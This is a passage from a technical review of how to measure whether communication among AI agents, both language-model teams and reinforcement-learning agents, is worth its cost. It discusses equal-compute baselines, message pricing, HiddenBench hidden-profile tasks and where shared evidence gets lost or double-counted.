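independent attempts. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, the agents write ten answers. They also read 20 messages, each costing half as much as an attempt, so the equivalent vote has 20 answers, not five. If agents reread the whole discussion in every round, the cost grows with the square of the number of rounds.

A baseline can be informative without matching the team's resources exactly. If it uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, it rules out a gain from communication. If it uses at least as many resources and scores worse, the team has an advantage over that baseline. Any other result leaves the question open. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule to results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, covering 14 combinations of model and question set. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents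 71.5% and a vote among five 74.7%. The vote scored higher than the debate with fewer resources, since it used only the debaters' first answers. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would make the debate seem helpful.

In nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, a team beat a single plain answer in 123 comparisons that also included a baseline of several sampled answers. In 53 of these comparisons, the team did not beat the sampled baseline.

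When evidence is divided, each voter should see only its own share, because that is all it would have without communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on such a task, where the facts pointed to the right answer only when combined. Debate beat a vote, but the vote had a smaller budget, so under the equal-cost rule this is not evidence that communication helped. Debate also scored below a placebo with mismatched message content, and below random guessing among the four options.

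Language-model teams with divided evidence can outperform a control that has all of it. *Consilience* (2026) compares controlled discussions among agents with divided facts against a control that had all the facts from the start and no discussion. With the best discussion policy, the teams matched or beat this control on 11 of 12 models, by an average of 13 percentage points. A model that receives everything at once may overlook facts or commit to an answer too early. Discussion also takes more computation, so a fair comparison would let the fully informed agent use the same amount. In TeamGym, by contrast, the fully informed model did far better than the teams.

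### What equal-compute comparisons have found

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same ceiling on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. The questions required several linked facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers solved them in turn and another agent wrote the answer. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticized each other. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

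| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. At every larger budget, a single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The budget was an upper limit, and the single agent often used much less. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question on its own and about twice as many in the sequential team. This strengthens the case for the single agent where it matched a team, but a difference in tokens used could explain other results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 3 to 5 points for debate on the harder set of questions.

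Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage by noting that a message computed from some context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. This explains the advantage only if the agent has the whole context and uses it well. To test the second condition, they corrupted the context for one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent still did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the team did better when 70% were. Adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the result in the same way.

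Tasks that require many actions give a more varied picture. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with the same tools and prompts and a matched budget for reasoning. Their independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Three other structures let agents communicate through a coordinator, directly with one another, or both. These are the average success rates on five of the six task sets:

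| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, the best team beat a single agent by 28 points, an 81% improvement. The work is easy to divide because separate agents can study news, company filings and operations. But agents that did not communicate gained about 20 of those points, so communication accounts for roughly 8, and a better way of combining the independent answers might have narrowed that gap.

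In the Minecraft results, the apparent benefit of communication depends on the baseline. Communication doubled the success rate compared with independent agents, but a single agent did far better than any team. Crafting an item can take as few as three steps, each depending on the one before. The teams assigned agents to look up recipes and check an inventory that everyone could already see.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because office work is an exception in their data and the regression behind it draws on only six task sets. The threshold also depends on an effect of team size that was not significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same task set.

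Matching the reasoning budgets also did not equalize the full cost. Kim and colleagues report that one agent achieved 2.8 to 5 times as much success per 1,000 tokens as communicating teams, although average success rates were almost the same, so the teams must have used more tokens in total.

Communication helps most clearly when agents discover different things as they work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. Communicating agents solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games as independent agents with the same model and resources per agent. In one game, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five won 13 of 20.

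Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, taking the best of several independent attempts worked better than communicating. In two games, the researchers also varied how many actions each agent could take. Five communicating agents, each with a full action allowance, beat one agent with five times that allowance on every level after the first. When the five shared a single allowance, they did worse than one agent.

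### Counting the whole cost

For language models, a reasonable account of what communication costs is

$$C = p_w W + p_r \sum_j L_j + p_x X + p_d D$$

$W$ is the number of tokens written in messages, $L_j$ is the number of message tokens that recipient $j$ reads, $X$ is the extra reasoning needed to use the messages, and $D$ is the delay. Each $p$ is the conversion rate from one of these quantities to units of reward.

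Suppose each of five agents writes a 200-token message to the other four. They write 1,000 tokens but read 4,000. If the messages stay in each recipient's context for three more calls and the system does not cache them, the total read rises to 16,000. If each agent then spends 150 tokens reconciling what it has read, that adds 750. Someone who counted only the messages as written would miss most of this. (Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, which is why the formula prices them separately.)

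Averages per agent can also obscure how much computation the whole team uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. Agents working in parallel can finish sooner while using more computation, so both the time until the final answer and the summed running time of all the calls are worth reporting.

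Learned messages are often best measured in bits, since one message may be a single bit and another a long vector. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, train agents with a penalty that grows with the length of each message. In a small test, a speaker tells a listener which of six places on a grid to go to. With almost no penalty, the pair used about 110 bits per episode and nearly always succeeded. A moderate penalty cut this to 90 bits without reducing the success rate. A heavy penalty cut it to a few bits, but the success rate fell to 55%.

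The speaker learned to use short messages for common destinations and long messages for rare ones, averaging 4.75 bits per message. This is still inefficient, because 3 bits are enough to identify six destinations. Measured bandwidth can therefore be well above what the task requires.

### A price, a budget or a curve

A designer can control communication in three ways. Let $r$ be the average reward and $\zeta$ the share of possible messages that agents send. With a penalty $\lambda$ on communication, training maximizes $r - \lambda\zeta$. With a fixed budget $\epsilon$, it maximizes $r$ while keeping $\zeta$ at or below $\epsilon$. The designer can also plot the best reward available at each level of communication and choose a point on the curve. A penalty is natural when the downside of sending messages can be expressed in units of reward, and a budget is natural when the channel has a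 hard limit. The curve is the most informative because readers who would set different penalties can all use it.

Lin, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Why and Whom to Communicate?*, build a system called COBE that constructs such a curve during training. At each step, it records how much the agents are communicating and the critic's estimate of future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It groups these records by level of communication, averages each group and drops any group that another beats on both counts. Of the remaining points $(\zeta_k, v_k)$, it chooses the one where the curve bends most:

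$$\kappa_k = \frac{(v_{k+1}-v_k)(\zeta_k-\zeta_{k-1}) - (v_k-v_{k-1})(\zeta_{k+1}-\zeta_k)}{\left[(v_{k+1}-v_{k-1})^2 + (\zeta_{k+1}-\zeta_{k-1})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

Training then pushes the agents' level of communication towards this point, the "knee" of the curve.

The knee is where the gain per unit of cost changes most sharply and further messages start to add much less. Lin, Zhang and Zeng describe it as the point of steepest gain per unit of cost, but on a curve with diminishing returns, that point is always at the low-cost end. The knee's position also depends on how the two axes are scaled. In addition, COBE's records do not show what would happen if agents communicated more or less in the same situation. Agents may stop communicating because the task is already going well, which would make silence look productive.

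COBE did well against five other systems that communicate. In a task where seven agents spread out to cover seven landmarks, it earned a reward of −6.2 while using 39% of possible messages. The best of the others earned −7.3 with 66%. Variants of COBE with a fixed message budget earned −7.8 with 40% of messages and −7.4 with 80%, so doubling the budget raised the reward by only 0.4.

A second task, in which seven predators chase three prey, provides enough data to test the knee against a range of prices. Lin, Zhang and Zeng trained teams to aim for four different points on the curve. The last three columns subtract a price for every percentage point of messages used:

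| Messages used | Reward | Net at 0.01 | Net at 0.05 | Net at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −8.1 | −8.4 | −9.5 | **−12.3** |
| 38% (COBE) | −7.2 | −7.6 | **−9.1** | −12.9 |
| 47% | −7.3 | −7.8 | −9.7 | −14.4 |
| 71% | −6.5 | **−7.2** | −10.1 | −17.2 |

COBE's choice is the best of the four when the penalty per message is between about 0.02 and 0.09. The team should send more messages below that range and fewer above it. Choosing the knee therefore implicitly assumes a range of penalties. The boundaries are approximate because the rewards have standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.0.

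All four teams communicated, so the results don't show whether communicating at all was worthwhile. With a communication penalty of 0.15, a team with no channel would beat all four if it scored above −12.3.

### When delay reverses the result

*VIL2C* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared communicating teams with a team trained without communication, and it accounted for the time agents spent waiting for messages. An agent repeats its previous action while it waits. In a task where four predators chased two faster prey, two of the communicating systems earned less reward than the team without communication. One was I2C, which chooses whom to contact, and the other divided bandwidth equally among all messages. Both waited for 30% of every step, so a shorter wait might have changed the result. The researchers would have missed this loss if they had treated messages as instant.

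Their own system, VIL2C, did better than the silent team and came close to one that received every message without delay. It scores the message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ by

$$\text{VoI}_{ij} = \frac{D\big(P(a_j \mid o_j, m_i) \,\|\, P(a_j \mid o_j)\big)}{\tau_{ij}}$$

The numerator is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recipient's action probabilities with and without the message, and $\tau_{ij}$ is the delay. The sender gives more bandwidth and transmission power to high-scoring messages, so they arrive sooner. The recipient stops waiting once the entropy of its action probabilities falls below a threshold. VIL2C's reward rose and then fell as the maximum waiting time increased.

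The score that Zhang, Sun and colleagues call the value of information measures influence per unit of delay, whether or not the influence helps. The stopping rule uses entropy over actions, so an agent with two equally good actions may keep waiting for messages it doesn't need. The evidence that VIL2C's messages were worth the delay is its higher reward compared with the silent team, not its scores.

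### Efficiency ratios

Researchers often summarize efficiency as a ratio. Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose three: message entropy divided by success rate, similarity between agents' messages divided by success rate, and success rate divided by the number of messages. Lower values are better for the first two, and higher values are better for the third.

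They compared one and two rounds of messages in a traffic task with five communication systems. The second round generally improved the first two ratios but lowered success per message by 29% to 50%. If a second round exactly doubles the number of messages, a 50% fall means that success did not change, while a 29% fall means that it rose by about 42%, which could easily be worth the extra messages. The ratio falls in both cases, so a lower ratio does not show whether the second round was worthwhile.

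Success per message also credits messages with success the team would have had without them. A team that succeeds 90% of the time without communicating, and still does so after sending one useless message, gets an excellent score. Subtracting the non-communicating team's reward and the cost of the messages from the communicating team's reward gives a net value that avoids both problems.

### A break-even calculation

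Let $G$ be the gain in reward per episode over the retrained baseline and $M$ the number of messages per episode. A penalty of $G/M$ per message would exactly cancel the gain.

Suppose a researcher trains ten teams with a channel and ten without. The communicating teams average 52 points per episode and the others 50, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs in each group. The gain is 2 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5^2/10 + 1.5^2/10} = 0.67$. For 18 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is 2.1 standard errors either side, or 0.6 to 3.4. If the teams send 40 messages per episode, the results are:

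| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per episode | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Break-even price per message | 0.050 | 0.015 to 0.085 |
| Net value at a price of 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Net value at a price of 0.06 | −0.4 | −1.8 to 1.0 |
| Net value at a price of 0.10 | −2.0 | −3.4 to −0.6 |

The interval for the gain excludes zero, so the researcher can report that communication raises reward. At a price of 0.06, however, the net value could be positive or negative, so the results don't show whether the gain exceeds the cost of communication. Distinguishing a net value of −0.4 from zero would take about 110 training runs in each group.

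The calculation assumes that every run sends 40 messages. If the number varies, it is better to subtract each run's communication cost from its reward and compute the interval from the net rewards. The break-even price is an average over all messages. A channel can increase net reward overall even if many of its messages cost more than they add to reward, so it helps to repeat the calculation for only the extra messages sent at the higher of two communication levels.

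The same calculation works for tokens. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compares a single answer with several ways of using five agents, over 7,350 cases each. Accuracy was 39.88% for a single answer and 42.20% for the best five-agent method, a gain of 2.32 percentage points. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would be about 0.7 to 3.9 points, so the gain is fairly clear. But the method that used the most tokens used 10.73 times as many as a single answer. Since it gained at most 2.32 points, each additional correct answer took at least as many extra tokens as 419 single answers.

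## Finding where useful evidence is lost

When a channel adds little to a team's reward, comparison with a retrained baseline does not show why. The agents may have had little useful evidence to share, or they may have had plenty and lost it between the sender's observation and the recipient's decision. In the second case, a better message could help far more than a channel that uses fewer resources.

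### How much of the gap a team recovers

The diagnosis starts with three scores on the same problems. $Y_{\text{pre}}$ is the score when each agent decides from its own evidence. $Y_{\text{post}}$ is the score after the agents communicate. $Y_{\text{full}}$ is the full-information reference, the score of a single decision-maker with all the evidence. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{post}} - Y_{\text{pre}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{pre}}}$$

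The share is 0 if communication adds nothing and 1 if the team does as well as the fully informed decision-maker. It is negative if communication makes the team do worse.

The ratio is unreliable when the gap is narrow. On a set of travel-planning problems in *Consilience*, ordinary discussion raised average accuracy from 25.4% to 49.8%, while models with all the facts scored only 36.6%. By the formula, the teams recovered 218% of the gap, mainly because the fully informed models used the facts poorly. Even an accurate ratio doesn't show the size of the gain, since half of a 2-point gap is only 1 point. It is best to report the three scores alongside the ratio.

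In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark designed to make the gap wide. Its 65 tasks are based on the "hidden profile", which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study how people pool information. The facts that everyone in the group knows favour a wrong option. Other facts, each known to only one member, reveal the right option when the group combines them. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

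In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

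Human groups often fail such tasks because they mostly discuss what all members already know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed this pattern in a meta-analysis covering 25 years of studies. They also found that when information was divided among members, groups chose the right option less often than when every member had the full information.

Li and colleagues tested 15 language models from four families. After discussion, teams averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, closed 59% of its gap, while GPT-5-Nano closed none. Models that scored high with full information did not reliably score high after discussion.

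The researchers also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four. The people recovered 54% of their gap in a 15-minute chat. GPT-4.1 recovered only 31% on the same tasks, although it did better than the people when it had all the facts. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks and 24 human groups.

The 15 models date from 2025. *Consilience* and *Proxifield* (2026) include results for newer ones:

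| Group | Before | After | Full information | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 20.5% | 57.0% | 85.9% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 16.7% | 49.8% | 90.7% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 17.3% | 72.6% | 94.0% | 72% |

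The largest Qwen3.5 model recovered more than any of the others, but newer models are not consistently better at sharing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered less than the people did, and the middle-sized Qwen3.5 model recovered less than the smallest. Discussion procedures differed between studies, so the comparison between model families is less reliable than the one among the three Qwen3.5 models.

### What HiddenBench selects for

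These scores come from teams that have to share evidence to succeed. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. Of 200 candidates, 143 failed this test. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often agents in ordinary work hold evidence that their teammates need.

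HiddenBench also makes rare facts look more valuable than they are in general. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model different selections of HiddenBench facts. It scored 91.3% with only the private facts, about 70% with all the facts, and 5.6% with only the shared ones. A rule that favours the facts that the fewest agents know would therefore do very well on this benchmark. Imel and colleagues then wrote 60 tasks in which either the helpful or the misleading facts could be private. On these tasks, the same model scored 64.0% with the rarest facts and 64.5% with randomly chosen ones.

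A team that leaves out misleading facts can beat the full-information reference. When simple rules steered the discussion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task in *Consilience*'s main test, recovering 105% of the gap.

### When the message format loses evidence

If a large part of the gap remains, the next step is to find out where the evidence went. Chu and Shen ask whether the message format can carry the necessary evidence (sufficiency), whether the sender chooses the right evidence (selection), and whether the recipient makes correct use of it (utilization). They generate tasks from known probabilities, so they can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, the best one possible, from any set of evidence. This allows a series of comparisons:

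| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Best forecast from all the evidence, against the model's own forecast from it | The model reasons poorly even when fully informed |
| Best forecast from all the evidence, against the best that the format allows | The format loses evidence |
| Best that the format allows, against the best forecast from the messages actually sent | The sender left out useful evidence |
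| Best forecast from the messages sent, against the recipient's forecast | The recipient misused what it received |

The connector case shows how a reporting format can lose all the useful evidence. Naming either type is enough to settle the question. But if each agent instead reports the probability of a match, both will honestly report 50% whatever they have seen, so the reports provide no information.

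Chu and Shen call the information that such reports discard the reporting loss. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $U$ all the private evidence, $S$ the evidence that everyone shares, and $P^*$ the exact probabilities that the agents would report. The reporting loss is

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*)$$

The first entropy is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve with the reports, and the second is the lowest with the evidence itself. In the connector case they are 1 bit and 0 bits, so the reporting loss is 1 bit. Because the definition assumes perfect reports, this loss comes from the report format, not from errors in the agents' estimates.

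Probabilities are enough if the private observations are independent of one another once the outcome and the shared evidence are known. The recipient can then combine $n$ reports exactly:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(Y=1 \mid S, U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit} P_i^* - (n-1)\operatorname{logit} \Pr(Y=1 \mid S)$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The subtraction is necessary because every agent has already included the shared evidence in its own report. Suppose a shared inspection puts the chance that a machine is faulty at 75%. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors also indicate a fault. Each agent reports an 87.5% chance of a fault. Adding the three logits without the subtraction counts the inspection three times and gives 99.7%, whereas the correct figure is 97.4%.

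Chu and Shen's monitoring task has this structure. For two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the corrected rule recovered the exact forecast on all 32 possible patterns of readings. Its expected log loss was 0.440 nats, compared with 0.514 for averaging the reports and 0.560 for adding logits without the correction.

The compatibility task extends the connector case. A product is suitable if its connector type matches the order and its capacity and temperature rating are high enough. One agent sees the order and the other sees the product. On 60 combinations, pooling the agents' probabilities with the corrected rule gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

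Even the pooled probabilities, at 44 out of 60, were right only about as often as always answering "incompatible" would be. That answer is correct for 46 of the 64 possible combinations, or 72%.

Chu and Shen tested whether reporting loss predicts the damage in advance by varying that loss across nine settings of another task. Two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code, which was informative only when combined with the other agent's bit. For the larger Qwen model, the extra log loss from pooling probabilities was within 0.020 nats of the predicted loss in every setting. The smaller model's mistakes hid this pattern. It gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases when reading the full facts, and with the penalty for these, probabilities appeared to work better than facts in six of the nine settings.

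### When the sender leaves evidence out

Even if a format can carry the right evidence, the sender still has to know what the recipient needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has an error code, and another has a manual of 16 or 64 entries that lists whether each code calls for service. If the agent with the manual must speak first, it has to send a number of bits proportional to the manual's length to make a reliable answer possible. If the other agent sends the code first, it needs only 6 bits to identify one of 64 entries, and the reply takes 1 bit.

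With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models. Sending entries in order until the space ran out gave 74. Only seven entries fitted, and they included the one needed in 29 cases. In the other 71, the final model had to guess, though it could do a little better than chance because exactly half of each manual's entries call for service. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods got all 100 right, so the advantage of asking came from telling the sender what to look for.

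When the larger Qwen model chose which entries to send without knowing the code, the score was 69. Of the 31 points missing from a perfect score, about 26 were lost by sending entries blindly in this format and about 5 by the model's choices. The model sent 4.9 entries on average, partly because its instructions suggested a maximum of five.

A more compact format removed the need to ask. Chu and Shen wrote the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits, each covering four entries, so all 64 entries fitted within the 64-token limit. Sending the whole manual then gave a correct answer in all 50 cases tested, as did asking first. Asking also took more computation because it required three calls to the model. With the original format, asking delivered 28 tokens instead of 61 but used 12,203 tokens of inference instead of 4,680.

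Letting an agent ask for evidence helps only if it actually asks. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from another family, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. When it could ask, it answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 when the sender filled the available space. But the final model answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. A researcher who didn't check the messages might have concluded that Gemma could not read the manual.

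Message audits also revealed a problem with the instructions. In a short discussion version of the compatibility task, the larger Qwen model made seven errors. In each case, the messages lacked a needed specification, and the same model answered correctly when given all the facts. The first speaker's three relevant facts would have fit within its 21-token limit, taking 19 tokens, but the instructions allowed it to send at most two. When each agent chose its facts separately and had more space, all 60 answers were correct.

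### When the recipient does not use the evidence

Finally, the recipient may receive everything it needs and still give the wrong answer. Chu and Shen expanded the manual to 1,024 entries and raised the message limit to 256 tokens, enough for the whole manual in hexadecimal form. The larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When they repeated the test with identical prompts but let the model use 32,768 reasoning tokens instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly. The original prompts therefore contained the information needed for the three missed cases, but three cases are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

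Asking first also gave 25 correct answers, with only 28 delivered tokens. But it used about 42,600 tokens of inference per case, roughly eight times as many as reading the full manual with the smaller reasoning allowance. Asking is better when the channel is more limited than computation, but sending the whole manual may be better when computation is more limited, even if it leads to some errors.

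How a message presents its facts can also affect how a recipient uses them. Imel and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to facts labelled as coming from several agents. In tasks where the misleading facts were the shared ones, removing these labels but none of the facts raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%.

### Withheld or unused

Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes in HiddenBench. In one test, they added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, a separate agent summarized the discussion after each round, so it could repeat only what others had already disclosed. They also designed a two-stage discussion. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The accuracy on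 18 tasks was:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Summarizing agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models can usually solve the tasks when the agents are forced to disclose their facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail mainly at getting facts into the discussion, not at reasoning about them. The GPT-4.1 results fit this conclusion well. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the large gain from summaries suggests another problem, since a summary adds no private evidence. Either the agents had overlooked facts already in the discussion, or the summaries prompted them to disclose more.

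The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the scores for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low. Elsewhere in the same study, GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% after discussion on the 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0% on all 65 tasks. The 18 tasks may have been unusually hard, or the baseline may have used different settings. The high scores under forced disclosure are therefore more informative than the gains.

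Forced disclosure also removed the limit on message length. In ordinary discussion, the instructions limited agents to one or two sentences per message, so an agent with several facts had to choose which to share. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their score on three tasks to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% that single agents with all the facts reached.

A newer model had the same difficulty with short messages. Imel and colleagues ran two-round HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The group vote was right 24.6% of the time, although the model scored 89.7% when given every fact. A text-matching check found that agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full. The check misses paraphrases and partial statements, so it probably underestimates disclosure. But accuracy was 25.6% after reading the entire transcript, compared with 35.9% after reading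 nothing, so the discussions were not passing on the information that mattered.

Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending an option made a Llama model reading the transcript 30.8 percentage points more accurate. It made no detectable difference for a Qwen model.

Longer discussions don't reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% with 5 rounds of discussion, 20.0% with 10, 23.3% with 15 and 13.3% with 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the standard errors are as large as 10 points, so the peak at 15 rounds could be chance. The largest Qwen3.5 model in *Proxifield* scored 71.5% with five rounds and 72.6% with fifteen, so nearly all the benefit came in the first five rounds.

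Discussion raised GPT-4.1's score by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of group size, because each size used different tasks and larger groups also had to combine more private facts. The three largest sizes had only five tasks each. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to divide the same facts among different numbers of agents.

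Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. Their agents divide up the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list. They measure the share of single-agent performance that a team loses:

$$\text{relative coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate of the team}}{\text{success rate of one agent with all the data}}$$

GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% to 49% of its single-agent performance with two agents, and 80% to 100% with 50 agents on the two harder groups of tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that the agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the simplest tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partly correct answers but only 62.0% for fully correct ones.

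Partial scores cannot settle this because they measure answers, not messages. An agent that never heard from one teammate could also come close to the right total. A more direct test would check which data reached the agent, then give the same data to a fresh copy of the model. The difference from HiddenBench is still plausible, because Silo-Bench agents know that each of them has part of the data. That gives them an obvious reason to exchange it, whereas HiddenBench agents don't know that their facts differ.

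### Tracing facts through real documents

When agents work from real documents, evidence can be lost before they communicate, because the sender may never find it. For each problem in TeamGym, Park and colleagues identify a minimal set of facts that settles the answer, so that removing any one of them leaves the answer uncertain. They can then vary which agent has each fact and trace which facts reach the discussion. Success fell by 22.9 points when the facts were divided among agents, and by another 19.9 points when agents had to find their facts in source documents. Someone who measured only the total drop might try to fix the communication channel, even though almost half of the drop came from the search.

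Useful evidence can also be lost because messages are too short. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit per message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

In the financial problems, the loss came from questions that were too narrow. Having a coordinator ask one agent at a time for specific information worked less well than letting agents take turns without questions. The difference was 17.8 points when each agent had one needed fact and 31.4 points when one agent had all but one of them. Nearly every agent with a needed fact spoke, so counting speakers would not have revealed the problem. Park and colleagues reran the exchanges with the same speakers in the same order, but replaced the coordinator's questions with an invitation to contribute. The extra disadvantage from concentrating the facts disappeared.

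They also used replays to separate what agents said from how the decision-maker used it. After reinforcement learning on financial problems, they took discussions from before and after training and had both the original and the trained model make the final decision:

| Discussion | Original model decides | Trained model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| After training | 56.6% | 56.8% |

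Changing the discussion raised the score by about 7 points, while changing the decision-maker made almost no difference. The improvement therefore came from communication, at least on these 40 validation problems.

More participation did not always bring more evidence into the discussion. On a separate set of 40 problems, training raised the share of discussions in which every agent spoke from 62.5% to 82.5%, but the share of needed facts that appeared in the transcripts stayed at 63.1%.

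## When sharing more evidence makes a team worse

Real teams often do worse when they receive an extra message, even if it is free. An ideal team never would, because its members could ignore the message and act as they would have without it. In the earlier examples, the harm came from trusting messages that were false or random. Honest messages can do as much damage if the recipient gives them the wrong weight.

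### The same evidence counted twice

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the recipient has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. A second sensor, with independent errors, is right 70% of the time. Two teammates truthfully report the same reading from the second sensor, but the recipient assumes that they used separate sensors.

The recipient's own reading favours one state by odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The reported reading has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, so the recipient should stick with its own reading if the two disagree. But if the recipient counts the report twice, the report's odds become 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44 to 1, which outweigh 4 to 1. The recipient then follows the weaker sensor every time the two sensors disagree, so its accuracy falls to 70%.

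The recipient still becomes more confident on average. The two sensors agree in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases, and the recipient then assigns a probability of 0.956 to the state they favour. In the other 38%, it assigns 0.576 to the state its teammates reported. The average entropy of its belief therefore falls from 0.722 bits before it hears anything to 0.62 × 0.260 + 0.38 × 0.983 = 0.535 bits afterwards.

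| | Average entropy | Average log loss | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits | 80% |
| Two copies, counted once | 0.645 bits | 0.645 bits | 80% |
| Two copies, counted twice | 0.535 bits | 0.716 bits | 70% |

Even log loss does not reveal the problem here. It is slightly lower with the double-counted reports than with no reports, although the recipient makes 50% more errors with them.

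The simplest remedy is to label each report with the observation it came from, so that the recipient can count each observation once. Without labels, the recipient should usually keep its own reading even when both reports oppose it. Following the reports whenever both oppose its reading would raise its accuracy from 80% to 82.6% if they were independent, but lower it by 10 points if they were copies. The recipient should therefore follow them only if it was at least 79% sure beforehand that they would be independent.

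### Models that make the same mistakes

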